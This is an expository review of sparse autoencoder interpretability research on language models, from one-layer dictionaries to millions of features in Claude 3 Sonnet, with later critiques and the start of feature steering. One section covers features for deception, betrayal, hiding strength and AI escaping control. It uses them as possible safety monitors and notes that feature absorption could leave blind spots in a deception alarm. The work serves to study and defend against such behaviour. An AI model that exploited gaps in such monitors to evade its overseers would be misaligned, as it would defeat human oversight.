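*L* is the transformer's ordinary prediction loss, *L*₀ is its loss when the MLP layer's activations are set to zero, and *L*ₛ is its loss when they are replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction. For example, if the three losses were 3.00, 4.00 and 3.21, the layer would reduce the loss by 1.00 and the reconstruction would reduce it by 0.79, so the autoencoder would have recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. This was the percentage recovered by the dictionary of 4,096 features, while the largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

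The researchers warned against taking these percentages at face value. They expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further reduction in loss needs many more features than the last. Going from 79% to 94.5% took 32 times as many features. The percentages also count everything in the reconstruction, including features nobody can interpret and weak activations that may be polysemantic. A high percentage therefore shows that the autoencoder reproduces the layer's useful output, but it doesn't show how much of that output anyone understands.

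Setting all the activations to zero is also too weak a baseline. It removes something the rest of the model always relies on, so *L*₀ is unusually bad and almost any replacement looks good beside it. In informal experiments that the paper mentions only in an appendix, a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similarly high percentages. By this measure, a layer with far fewer neurons would also count as explaining most of the original.

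A stricter test would replace each feature's activation with the one its written explanation predicts and measure the loss. This would score the explanations as well as the dictionary. The researchers did not attempt this test, which they estimated would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens. They still thought the 79% measured something real, because removing individual features had damaged the predictions those features were supposed to support.

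### One base64 feature becomes three

In the dictionary of 512 features, one feature seems to respond to every token of a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 features has three base64 features, which together cover roughly the same tokens, and the dictionary of 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues named this pattern "feature splitting".

One of the three features responds mainly to letters and another to digits. Both raise the logits of largely the same tokens, but the digit feature raises the logits of digits much less. This is because the tokenizer would normally combine two consecutive digits into one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to be followed by another digit. Distinguishing letters from digits therefore helps the model predict the next token even when the string is random.

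The third feature had no obvious rule. The first clue was that it responds particularly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The researchers decoded the feature's strongest examples and found readable text in ASCII, a basic set of characters for English and computer code. None of the strongest examples for the letter and digit features contained such text. The 512-neuron model distinguished base64 strings that encode readable text from other base64 strings, which nobody had thought to look for.

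This lends a little support to the argument that a complete list would include features nobody had thought of. But the dictionary only supplied an unexplained unit. People had to notice a clue and know enough about base64 to decode it. They were already interested in base64 because they had found a neuron for it in an earlier model. An equally surprising feature among the other 4,000 could easily go unnoticed.

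Features can also work in sequence. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for words in capitals and a feature for underscores alternate as the model writes names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Each raises the probability of tokens that activate the other at the next step. In a much larger dictionary, a chain of features produces part of a standard phrase from software licences, which the model appears to have memorised.

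### What splitting means for a complete list

Features that come from the same split have similar directions. In the toy networks, most features had spread out to avoid interference, but here they form clusters. Bricken and colleagues suspected that this happens mainly because related features have similar effects on the output. Two base64 features can overlap heavily without much harm if they predict nearly the same tokens.

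*Towards Monosemanticity* conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of features, and that a smaller one gives a summary in which each feature stands for a cluster of the ideal ones. If so, choosing the wrong size would do little harm, and researchers could start with a coarse dictionary and use a finer one where the details matter. But features in one dictionary can also merge to form those in a larger one, so the pattern is not a neat tree.

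The word "the" is a harder case. The smallest dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which makes next words such as "denominator" more likely. A larger dictionary has a feature for "the" in machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for "the" in physics, which does the same for "Lagrangian". In one of the largest dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

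The sparsity penalty may have produced some of these, since it favours one unit for a combination, such as "the" in a physics text, over separate features for the word and the subject. Bricken and colleagues thought the model probably uses some combined features itself, because they allow sharper predictions. With separate features, it could only add the logits of tokens that follow "the" to those of tokens common in physics. They could not determine how many of the hundred features came from the penalty and how many from the model.

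Splitting also undermined one reason for choosing a small model, the hope that a dictionary of practical size would cover all its features. Larger dictionaries kept revealing more features, including rarer ones, and the researchers concluded that even the largest, with 256 features for every neuron, did not capture every feature in the layer. They also raised the possibility that there is no correct number of features. If some features form continuous families instead of separate directions, an autoencoder could keep dividing them indefinitely.

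### A model with shuffled weights

Some features might describe the training text and reveal little about the model. For example, one feature responds to an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE*, because citations of PLOS journals make up at least one in 10,000 tokens of the data. To see which features the text alone could produce, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in transformer A, which kept the same numbers but destroyed what the model had learned. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

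Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". The researchers could not make sense of others, which responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

When Claude explained the features and predicted their activations, by contrast, the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. The appendix attributes this to the single-token features, which are trivial to explain and predict. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons. The shuffled model's features also had no intelligible effect on the output. Claude was 50% accurate at predicting which tokens they promote, the same as guessing.

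Heap, Lawson and colleagues extended this control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), the later version of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The scores of trained and random models differed more at the smaller sizes. When the researchers gave a token a new random embedding each time it occurred, scores fell to about chance. The high scores on random models therefore depend on a token having the same embedding every time it occurs.

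A random network may produce features because it preserves sparsity already present in its input. If an input is a sum of a few directions, *x* = *Dz* with *z* sparse, then multiplying it by any weights *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but keeps the same few features active. Ordinary text is sparse in this sense. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations look sparser than their inputs, and left open which effect matters more.

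Heap and colleagues' results agree with the 2023 control better than their description of it suggests. They say that automated scores in the control separated the trained model from the random one, but the appendix to *Towards Monosemanticity* reports the reverse for scores based on activations. Both studies also found that the trained and random models' features differ. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate a feature in the Pythia models. This variety increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect of more abstract features, but not in random models. They explicitly did not conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

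Two studies from 2026 found other measures that distinguish trained models from randomly initialised ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* compared public dictionaries, made by the same method, for a small trained model and a randomly initialised copy. In all ten layers, the trained model's feature directions shared the available dimensions more unevenly. This is evidence, from only one pair of models, that a dictionary's geometry depends on the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that many features of a trained GPT-2 reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, while most features of a random GPT-2 do not.

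Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed parts of it at random values, or kept its feature directions close to their random starting points, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3. These constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They also did as well on a test of whether one attribute of the model's output could be changed without affecting others (0.73 against 0.72).

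This weakens the survey of typical features more than it weakens the case for the Arabic-script feature. A good average score is weak evidence if a partly random dictionary can score nearly as well. The five tests of the Arabic-script feature examined a single direction. Its effects on the output were consistent with what activated it, and a second model had a close counterpart.

### The same features in a second model

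Olah and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that different models tend to form the same features, a tendency called universality. Bricken and colleagues measured it by matching each feature in transformer A's dictionary with the feature in B's whose activations correlated best with it. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the two models' neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the features, since each had about eight times as many possible matches, but the gap is large. The researchers also noticed that several features resembled ones from other work, including the base64 neuron in Anthropic's earlier models and a German detector that another researcher had found.

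Towards Monosemanticity took the frequent agreement between autoencoders trained on two models as evidence that features "have some existence beyond individual models". If the features were accidents of training an autoencoder, the two should not agree so often. The paper remained agnostic about whether models are really made of features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the method more directly. They trained autoencoders on the same language model and the same data, in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder direction and by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

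Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for an MLP layer in Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had an explanation that scored 0.865 out of 1, although its closest match in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. So a single dictionary probably misses many interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

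This weakens the case for universality, but it does not contradict the median of 0.72. Bricken and colleagues compared activations and allowed several features to have the same match, a looser standard than pairing directions one to one. They also used ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose got their low figures from the newer TopK design, and found that L1 autoencoders learn the same features more often. Earlier studies of L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 had reported that more than 90% of features were shared, though with smaller dictionaries.

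Gerasimov and colleagues compared autoencoder designs on one layer of GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other training runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Design | Average active features | Stable | Unstable | Explained variance |
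|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The 2023 design therefore produced the most reproducible features of the three but had the highest reconstruction error. Choosing an autoencoder for its low reconstruction error would have favoured less reproducible features.

Reconstruction is also a poor guide to how much data an autoencoder needs. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 2B almost as well as one trained on 500 million. But with a variant of TopK, only 2% of their features matched those of the 500-million-token dictionary, compared with 29% after training on 50 million tokens. For L1 autoencoders, the share rose from 28% to 47% over the same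 increase in data. This supports Bricken and colleagues' decision to use 8 billion activations, which they made because more data seemed to give sharper features.

More data does not remove the problem entirely. In the TopK experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Removing these features did little harm to the model's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more. Explanations of the unstable features also tended to mention surface details such as capital letters and fragments of words.

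The unstable features of different runs also occupied much the same region of activation space. The autoencoder may be finding the same plane each time but describing it with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 more confined to a single plane. Autoencoders trained on the same data recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The experiment shows that this mechanism can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in language models.

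On this account, some parts of a layer have a reproducible shape but no unique list of features. Ghosh and colleagues cite a related finding by Lan and colleagues (2024) that features span similar spaces even in different language models. Researchers could still favour recurring features when building a catalogue. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary TopK dictionary and reconstructed activations nearly as well, but producing it required training several autoencoders.

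## Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues had catalogued the features of a model whose only MLP layer had 512 neurons. Nobody knew whether the method would also work on the models people use, because it might cost too much or large models might work in a fundamentally different way. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model in Anthropic's commercial range, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They studied the same version that customers were using, which had received extra training to turn it into an assistant.

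### One layer, three dictionaries

The researchers again trained their autoencoders on activations from a single place in the model, the residual stream halfway through. They chose it because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and because they expected the middle of the model to hold its most abstract features. They also worried that a large model may spread one feature over several layers. The residual stream combines what earlier layers contribute to such a feature but lacks what later layers add, and the researchers considered this a fundamental problem that they had only partly avoided.

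They trained three ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, much like the earlier ones.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Remaining live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

A feature counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so some "dead" features might respond to something very rare. The researchers nevertheless expected better training to reduce the number of dead features. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in this one layer, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

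### Choosing the size with scaling laws

Training a dictionary of 34 million features takes a lot of compute, so the researchers could not try many versions and keep the best. They used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller training runs to predict the results of larger ones. The compute an autoencoder needs is proportional to its number of features times its number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, doubling the features halves the number of steps.

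Templeton and colleagues varied the number of features and the number of training steps to find the combination with the lowest loss for each amount of compute. This loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by about the same proportion. The best numbers of features and steps also followed power laws, and the number of features grew somewhat faster. The researchers used these trends to decide how long to train the largest dictionary, and a similar trend to set its learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment during training.

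The dictionary with the lowest loss does not necessarily have the best features. The researchers gave the L1 penalty a weight of five. Dictionaries with a low loss at that weight tended to have interpretable features, but the researchers had little confidence that five was the best weight or that this was the best loss. They also found that a modified penalty improved the usual measures but made the features less interpretable, and they did not know why.

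The loss can also fall without the autoencoder finding any new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled what happens if some features occupy several dimensions, like the continuous families that Bricken and colleagues had worried about. Under some conditions, an autoencoder then learns far fewer features than it has units, because it can keep lowering its loss by dividing the same few features more finely. Whether real autoencoders do this is still an open question.

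### Bridges, bugs and functions that add

One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation in every language. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text, so the feature is unlikely to be merely a pattern in that training data.

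The tests of the Arabic-script feature had used a program to recognise Arabic. No program can recognise text about brain science in the same way, so the researchers had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match with the description). Strong activations matched the descriptions well, and weak ones less so. The researchers had picked these four features for their simple interpretations. They had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity, which would require an unbiased sample of all the text about a concept.

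The researchers examined a feature for errors in code more closely, ruling out simpler explanations one at a time. They first noticed it in a short Python program with a variable misspelled as "rihgt".

- It might have been specific to Python, but it also responded to the same mistake in the languages C and Scheme.
- It might have detected typos in general, but it did not respond to "turn rihgt" in English directions.
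- It might have detected typos in code, but it also responded to division by zero, invalid inputs and attempts to add text to a number.

The researchers concluded that the feature represents many kinds of error in code, though probably not all. Changing its activation changed the model's output in ways that fit this conclusion.

Another feature responds to the names of functions that perform addition. If a program defines a function "bar" that adds two numbers, the feature is active when "bar" appears later, but not if "bar" multiplies them. It is also active if "bar" only calls a second function that does the adding. Nothing in the word "bar" indicates addition, so the feature must depend on the rest of the program. The one-layer model had no comparable feature.

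### Are these just neurons?

Templeton and colleagues tested whether features in the residual stream were copies of single neurons from earlier MLP layers, which could have been read without an autoencoder. They compared a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When they looked at a sample of these best matches, the neuron and the feature had almost nothing in common.

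The features were also easier to interpret than neurons. Claude 3 Opus did significantly better on 100 random features than on 100 random neurons in the automated test that Bricken and colleagues had used. Because the sample was random, this result supports the main claim that the method works on a large model. However, Heap, Korznikov and their colleagues showed that average scores of this kind can be high even when the model or autoencoder is randomised. The low correlations between features and neurons don't have this weakness, but they show only that the features differ from neurons, not that the features are the units the model uses.

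### London boroughs and rare concepts

Most measures of coverage, such as loss recovered, depend on how well a reconstruction works. Templeton and colleagues also tested coverage more directly by comparing the dictionary with facts the model can state. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough and dozens of streets in many of them. In the dictionary of 34 million features, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

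To look for a feature representing a concept, "Scaling Monosemanticity" gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. This method could miss a feature that ranked sixth or had a poor explanation. Even if a concept has no feature of its own, the reconstruction may still contain the information. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

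Larger dictionaries covered more concepts. For example, near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features that the smallest lacks. Some of the additional features came only from feature splitting, as when one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how common it was. The researchers checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in data similar to the autoencoder's training text. Common elements nearly always had a feature, and rare ones usually did not. In all four categories, a concept had about an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For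 the largest dictionary, with 12 million live features, this threshold is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

A rule like this makes sense if a dictionary learns the most common concepts first. In many collections, the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* times as common as the first, a pattern known as Zipf's law. If concepts follow this pattern, the rarest one to get a feature in a dictionary of *N* features would have a frequency proportional to 1/*N*. The researchers offered this explanation only as speculation.

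The rule also gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for a more complete dictionary. Capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require about a billion live features. If the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute is proportional to the number of features times the amount of data, so ten times as many features would require a hundred times as much compute. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would take about 7,000 times the compute of the largest run, if these trends continued.

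Templeton and colleagues thought they had quite likely found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist, even in the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total and no way to tell when they had reached it. They believed that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet had. They called this untenable and said the field needed far more efficient methods. This is a serious problem for the enumeration argument, because ordinary testing is also likely to miss rare concepts.

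### Features for deception, sycophancy and bias

The hope behind the enumeration argument was to find features that matter for safety, and the dictionaries contain many that look relevant.

| Topic | Examples of what the features respond to |
|---|---|
| Deception and power | Secrecy; manipulation; betrayal after winning trust; biding one's time while hiding one's strength |
| Sycophancy | Extravagant praise; sarcastic praise; expressions of fellow feeling such as "me too" |
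| Bias | Slurs and hatred; discussion of gender differences between professions |
| Insecure code | Security flaws; hidden "backdoors" that let an attacker in |
| Dangerous content | Biological weapons; scam emails |

Some of these features are very general. The backdoor feature responds to discussion of software backdoors and also to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. The feature for security flaws responds to both flawed code and abstract discussion of such flaws. The researchers found this somewhat encouraging, because a feature learned from training text that discusses a danger in general terms might also respond to specific cases that nobody has seen before.

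"Scaling Monosemanticity" warns repeatedly against reading much into the existence of features related to deception. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Elhage and colleagues had already conceded that a model must represent deception just to follow a novel. The examples that most strongly activate the betrayal feature are similarly ordinary, including companies that fill a service with advertisements once they dominate the market and prosecutors who go back on a deal. The feature could be active whenever the model reads about betrayal, even if the model never plans to betray anyone.

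The same caution applies to the model's representation of itself. The researchers asked it questions such as "How do you feel?" and excluded features that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, being trapped, insincerely saying "I'm fine", and AI escaping human control. This does not show that the model has feelings or hostile goals. A feature for dangerous AI might be active during a statement that training made the model harmless, and features for emotions might be active during a statement that it has none.

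Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had objected that a feature for guns shows only that a model can recognise a gun. Templeton and colleagues largely accepted the point and wrote that their work did not show that any of the features were useful for safety. The more important question was when the features become active, and a satisfactory answer would probably require tracing the circuits they belong to.

Nobody can read through millions of features, so the researchers found these by writing prompts about topics that concerned them and checking which features were active. They narrowed the results with contrasting prompts and with descriptions written by Claude. For insecure code, they fitted a classifier to a small set of safe and unsafe programs. The autoencoder had not been told which features to learn, but people still had to choose which ones to look for once it was trained. This is an improvement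 on choosing targets before training, since one dictionary can be searched any number of times, and a search sometimes turns up something unexpected, like the ghosts. A danger that nobody thinks to search for could still go unnoticed.

### Features with holes in them

If a catalogue did contain a feature for deception, anyone using it as an alarm would need it to be active in every case of deception. Templeton and colleagues had tested this sensitivity far less thoroughly than specificity. Four months later, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that sensitivity can fail systematically.

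The problem arises when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always has the feature "starts with S". Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and each is active at strength 1. An accurate dictionary needs two active units to rebuild the activation for "short". But a dictionary can also contain a unit whose direction is a mixture of the two, which rebuilds the activation perfectly by itself at a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

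| Token | One unit for each true feature | L1 | "Short" unit absorbs "starts with S" | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | "starts with S" | 1 | "starts with S" | 1 |
| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | 2 | "short" only | 1.41 |

The absorbed version is equally accurate and has a lower penalty, so training favours it, but the "starts with S" feature no longer activates on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It differs from ordinary feature splitting, in which a feature for the letter L might divide into one for capitals and one for lower case, both easy to find and describe. After absorption, a feature still seems to mean "starts with S", but it has exceptions that are hard to guess. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, gives "pig" and "mammal" as another pair at risk of absorption.

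Chanin and colleagues first produced the effect with artificial data. An autoencoder recovered four independent features perfectly. When the researchers changed the data so that one feature occurred only with another, the autoencoder absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one and left the other two unchanged.

They then looked for absorption in language models, using first letters because the right answer is known for every token. In an autoencoder that Google DeepMind had released for its model Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. But the feature did not activate on "short", even though the model can identify that word's first letter. A separate feature for "short" activated instead. Its direction overlapped with the S direction only about a fifth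 as much as the main S feature's did, but it was about five times as active, which made up for the smaller overlap.

To test whether the model used this hidden component, the researchers switched off each active feature in turn. Removing the "short" feature impaired the model's ability to give the first letter far more than removing any other. After they took the S component out of that feature, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. This evidence is convincing because it shows where the missing information is and that the model depends on it.

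They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they had trained themselves on two other models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, so scaling up did not remove it. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly takes over. *SAEBench* later extended the measure to partial cases and to cases where several features together take over from the main one.

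Absorption is harder to detect in safety-relevant features than in first-letter features, because spelling shows when a first-letter feature should have activated. A deception feature might fail to activate on a particular kind of lie because a more specific feature has absorbed that case, and no comparable rule would reveal the gap. This weakens the hope that a general feature will also catch unfamiliar cases, though the rate of absorption may differ between deception features and first-letter features.

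Researchers have tried to reduce absorption by changing how autoencoders train. *C²R* (2026) traces absorption to a penalty that treats each input separately, and adds a term that rewards using the same feature consistently across inputs. It reports much less splitting and absorption, with no loss in reconstruction quality. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features as parents and children and ties a child's activity to its parent's, so that a feature for "short" could not replace the one for "starts with S". It reports results at least as good as those of two other designs. A tree suits letters and animals, but may suit other concepts less well, because features can merge as well as split in larger dictionaries.

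### What the reconstructions leave out

Absorption affects the features in a dictionary, but a separate problem is that the dictionary fails to reconstruct part of each activation. If this error consists only of features that the autoencoder has not learned yet, a larger dictionary should eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this idea on public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

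Weighted sums of the original activation's values predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A missing feature with its own direction should be partly predictable this way, because a weighted sum can recover it from the activation. The unpredicted part was called nonlinear error.

As dictionaries grew, the predictable part shrank, as expected if larger dictionaries were learning the missing features. In the middle layers, which were studied most closely, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size across several orders of magnitude of dictionary size when the number of active features was held fixed. It fell somewhat in other layers, though the evidence there was weaker. If the middle-layer trend continues, no dictionary of this kind will explain everything, however large.

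Engels and colleagues then tested whether the two kinds of error differ. They chose an autoencoder whose error was about half of each kind, and trained a new autoencoder on each half. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences fit the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, but they don't show that it contains none.

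The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. Restoring either kind of error to the reconstruction improved them roughly in proportion to the size of the error restored. Choosing the active features from the same dictionary with a slower, more accurate method reduced the total error slightly but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so the encoder was not the cause.

Nobody has published the same analysis for Claude 3 Sonnet, where up to 35% of the variance was unexplained. But the result weakens the assumption behind the estimate of a billion features, which is that whatever the dictionaries missed consists of more features like those already found.

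### Is there one right list?

A list of a model's features can be complete only if there is a fact about which features belong on it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) concluded that the autoencoders they studied do not find features that are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into simpler features).

Researchers tested completeness by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones for the same layer of GPT-2 small. An added feature that improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction carries information that was missing, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of these responded to "make sure", and when it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose twice as much as the larger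 one's. Small dictionaries therefore miss some things entirely and describe others too coarsely. This is consistent with the earthquake features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Their evidence on atomicity is more surprising. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although the smaller one is simpler and contains the same information. A larger dictionary can therefore be further from the basic features than a smaller one.

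Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder described each direction using about four of 2,304 simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled features that a small autoencoder learns directly from the model.

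This shows that many features have interpretable parts, but it doesn't quite show that they are nothing more than those parts. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Related concepts can also have similar directions, so Einstein's direction could lie near that of "scientist" and still be a separate feature. Leask and colleagues acknowledged they had studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. They advised trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task, which amounts to giving up on a single catalogue of features.

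*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a more modest standard, which is whether repeated training runs agree on the features. Nobody knows the true features, but runs that disagree cannot all have produced the true list. By this standard, Paulo and Belrose's results were discouraging, and those of Gerasimov and colleagues were mixed.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for a single list of features. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed list, and that the features occur in every combination and at freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, it proves that any dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least *K* features at once, and that any other suitable exact dictionary with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least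 2*K*.

Their example is a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree alone, which takes "sidewalktree" plus another new word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better overall. This argument doesn't apply to the coloured shapes because they don't meet its assumptions. No shape is both red and blue, and if colour and shape always have the same strength, one direction can represent the pair exactly. So the disagreement depends partly on how freely features combine in a real model, which neither study measured directly.

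The theory also predicts that a dictionary too small to hold the whole list should, with a suitable level of sparsity, recover the most common features first. Larger dictionaries should keep those and add rarer ones. This resembles the frequency rule in Claude 3 Sonnet. Peng and colleagues tested the prediction with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while for PCA the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.

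Peng and colleagues also found that a general feature can disappear as a dictionary grows and return when it grows further. For three hierarchies, including places and biological species, the two largest dictionary sizes recovered both the general and the specific features best. This seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues, who saw more absorption in larger dictionaries. The difference might come from the choice of sparsity, which is crucial in the theory, or from the models. Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which summarise a whole text as one list of numbers, rather than the middle layers of models that generate text.

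These results make it harder to dismiss the idea of a true list, at least for common features, but they help less with rare ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that failed to reappear between training runs were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Engels and colleagues also measured a nonlinear error that does not fit a theory in which every activation is exactly a sum of a few features. A catalogue could be reliable for common concepts and still be incomplete and unstable for those a model uses once in a billion tokens.

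## Golden Gate Claude and steering with features

Templeton and colleagues labelled each feature based on the text and images that activated it. Such a label doesn't show whether the feature influences what Claude 3 Sonnet writes. To test this, the researchers changed the activations of single features while the model ran and looked at the output, a technique called feature steering. Anthropic then let the public try one of these altered models under the name Golden Gate Claude.

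Steering experiments are relevant to three claims that are easy to confuse: that a feature has a causal effect on the output, that this effect matches the feature's label, and that steering controls a model better than other methods do. The evidence for a causal effect is strong. Effects often match labels, but not reliably. In the comparisons so far, prompting has worked better than steering.

### How clamping works

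Clamping a feature means holding it at a chosen value. The model runs normally up to the layer that the dictionary describes. Then, at every token, the procedure is to

1. encode the activation *x* to get the activation *c*ᵢ of every feature;
2. decode these to get the reconstruction *x̂*, and set aside the error *x* − *x̂*, the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct;
3. replace the chosen feature's activation with a value *v* and decode again;
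4. add the error back and let the later layers run on the result.

Suppose a dictionary has one feature pointing along (1, 0) and another along (0, −1), and the activation is (3.2, −2.1). The encoder assigns the features values of 3 and 2, so the reconstruction is (3, −2) and the error is (0.2, −0.1). Clamping the second feature to 10 changes the reconstruction to (3, −10). Adding the error back gives (3.2, −10.1), which is passed to the later layers.

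If the reconstruction error were not added back, the activations at every token would lose whatever the dictionary misses, and the researchers could not have separated the feature's effect from the effect of that loss.

Because the decoder only adds up directions, the whole procedure amounts to

*x*′ = *x* + (*v* − *c*ᵢ)*f*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the feature's direction. In the example, this adds 8 × (0, −1). On the many tokens where the feature is inactive, clamping simply adds *v* times its direction. Some later studies skip the encoder and add a fixed multiple of the direction everywhere.

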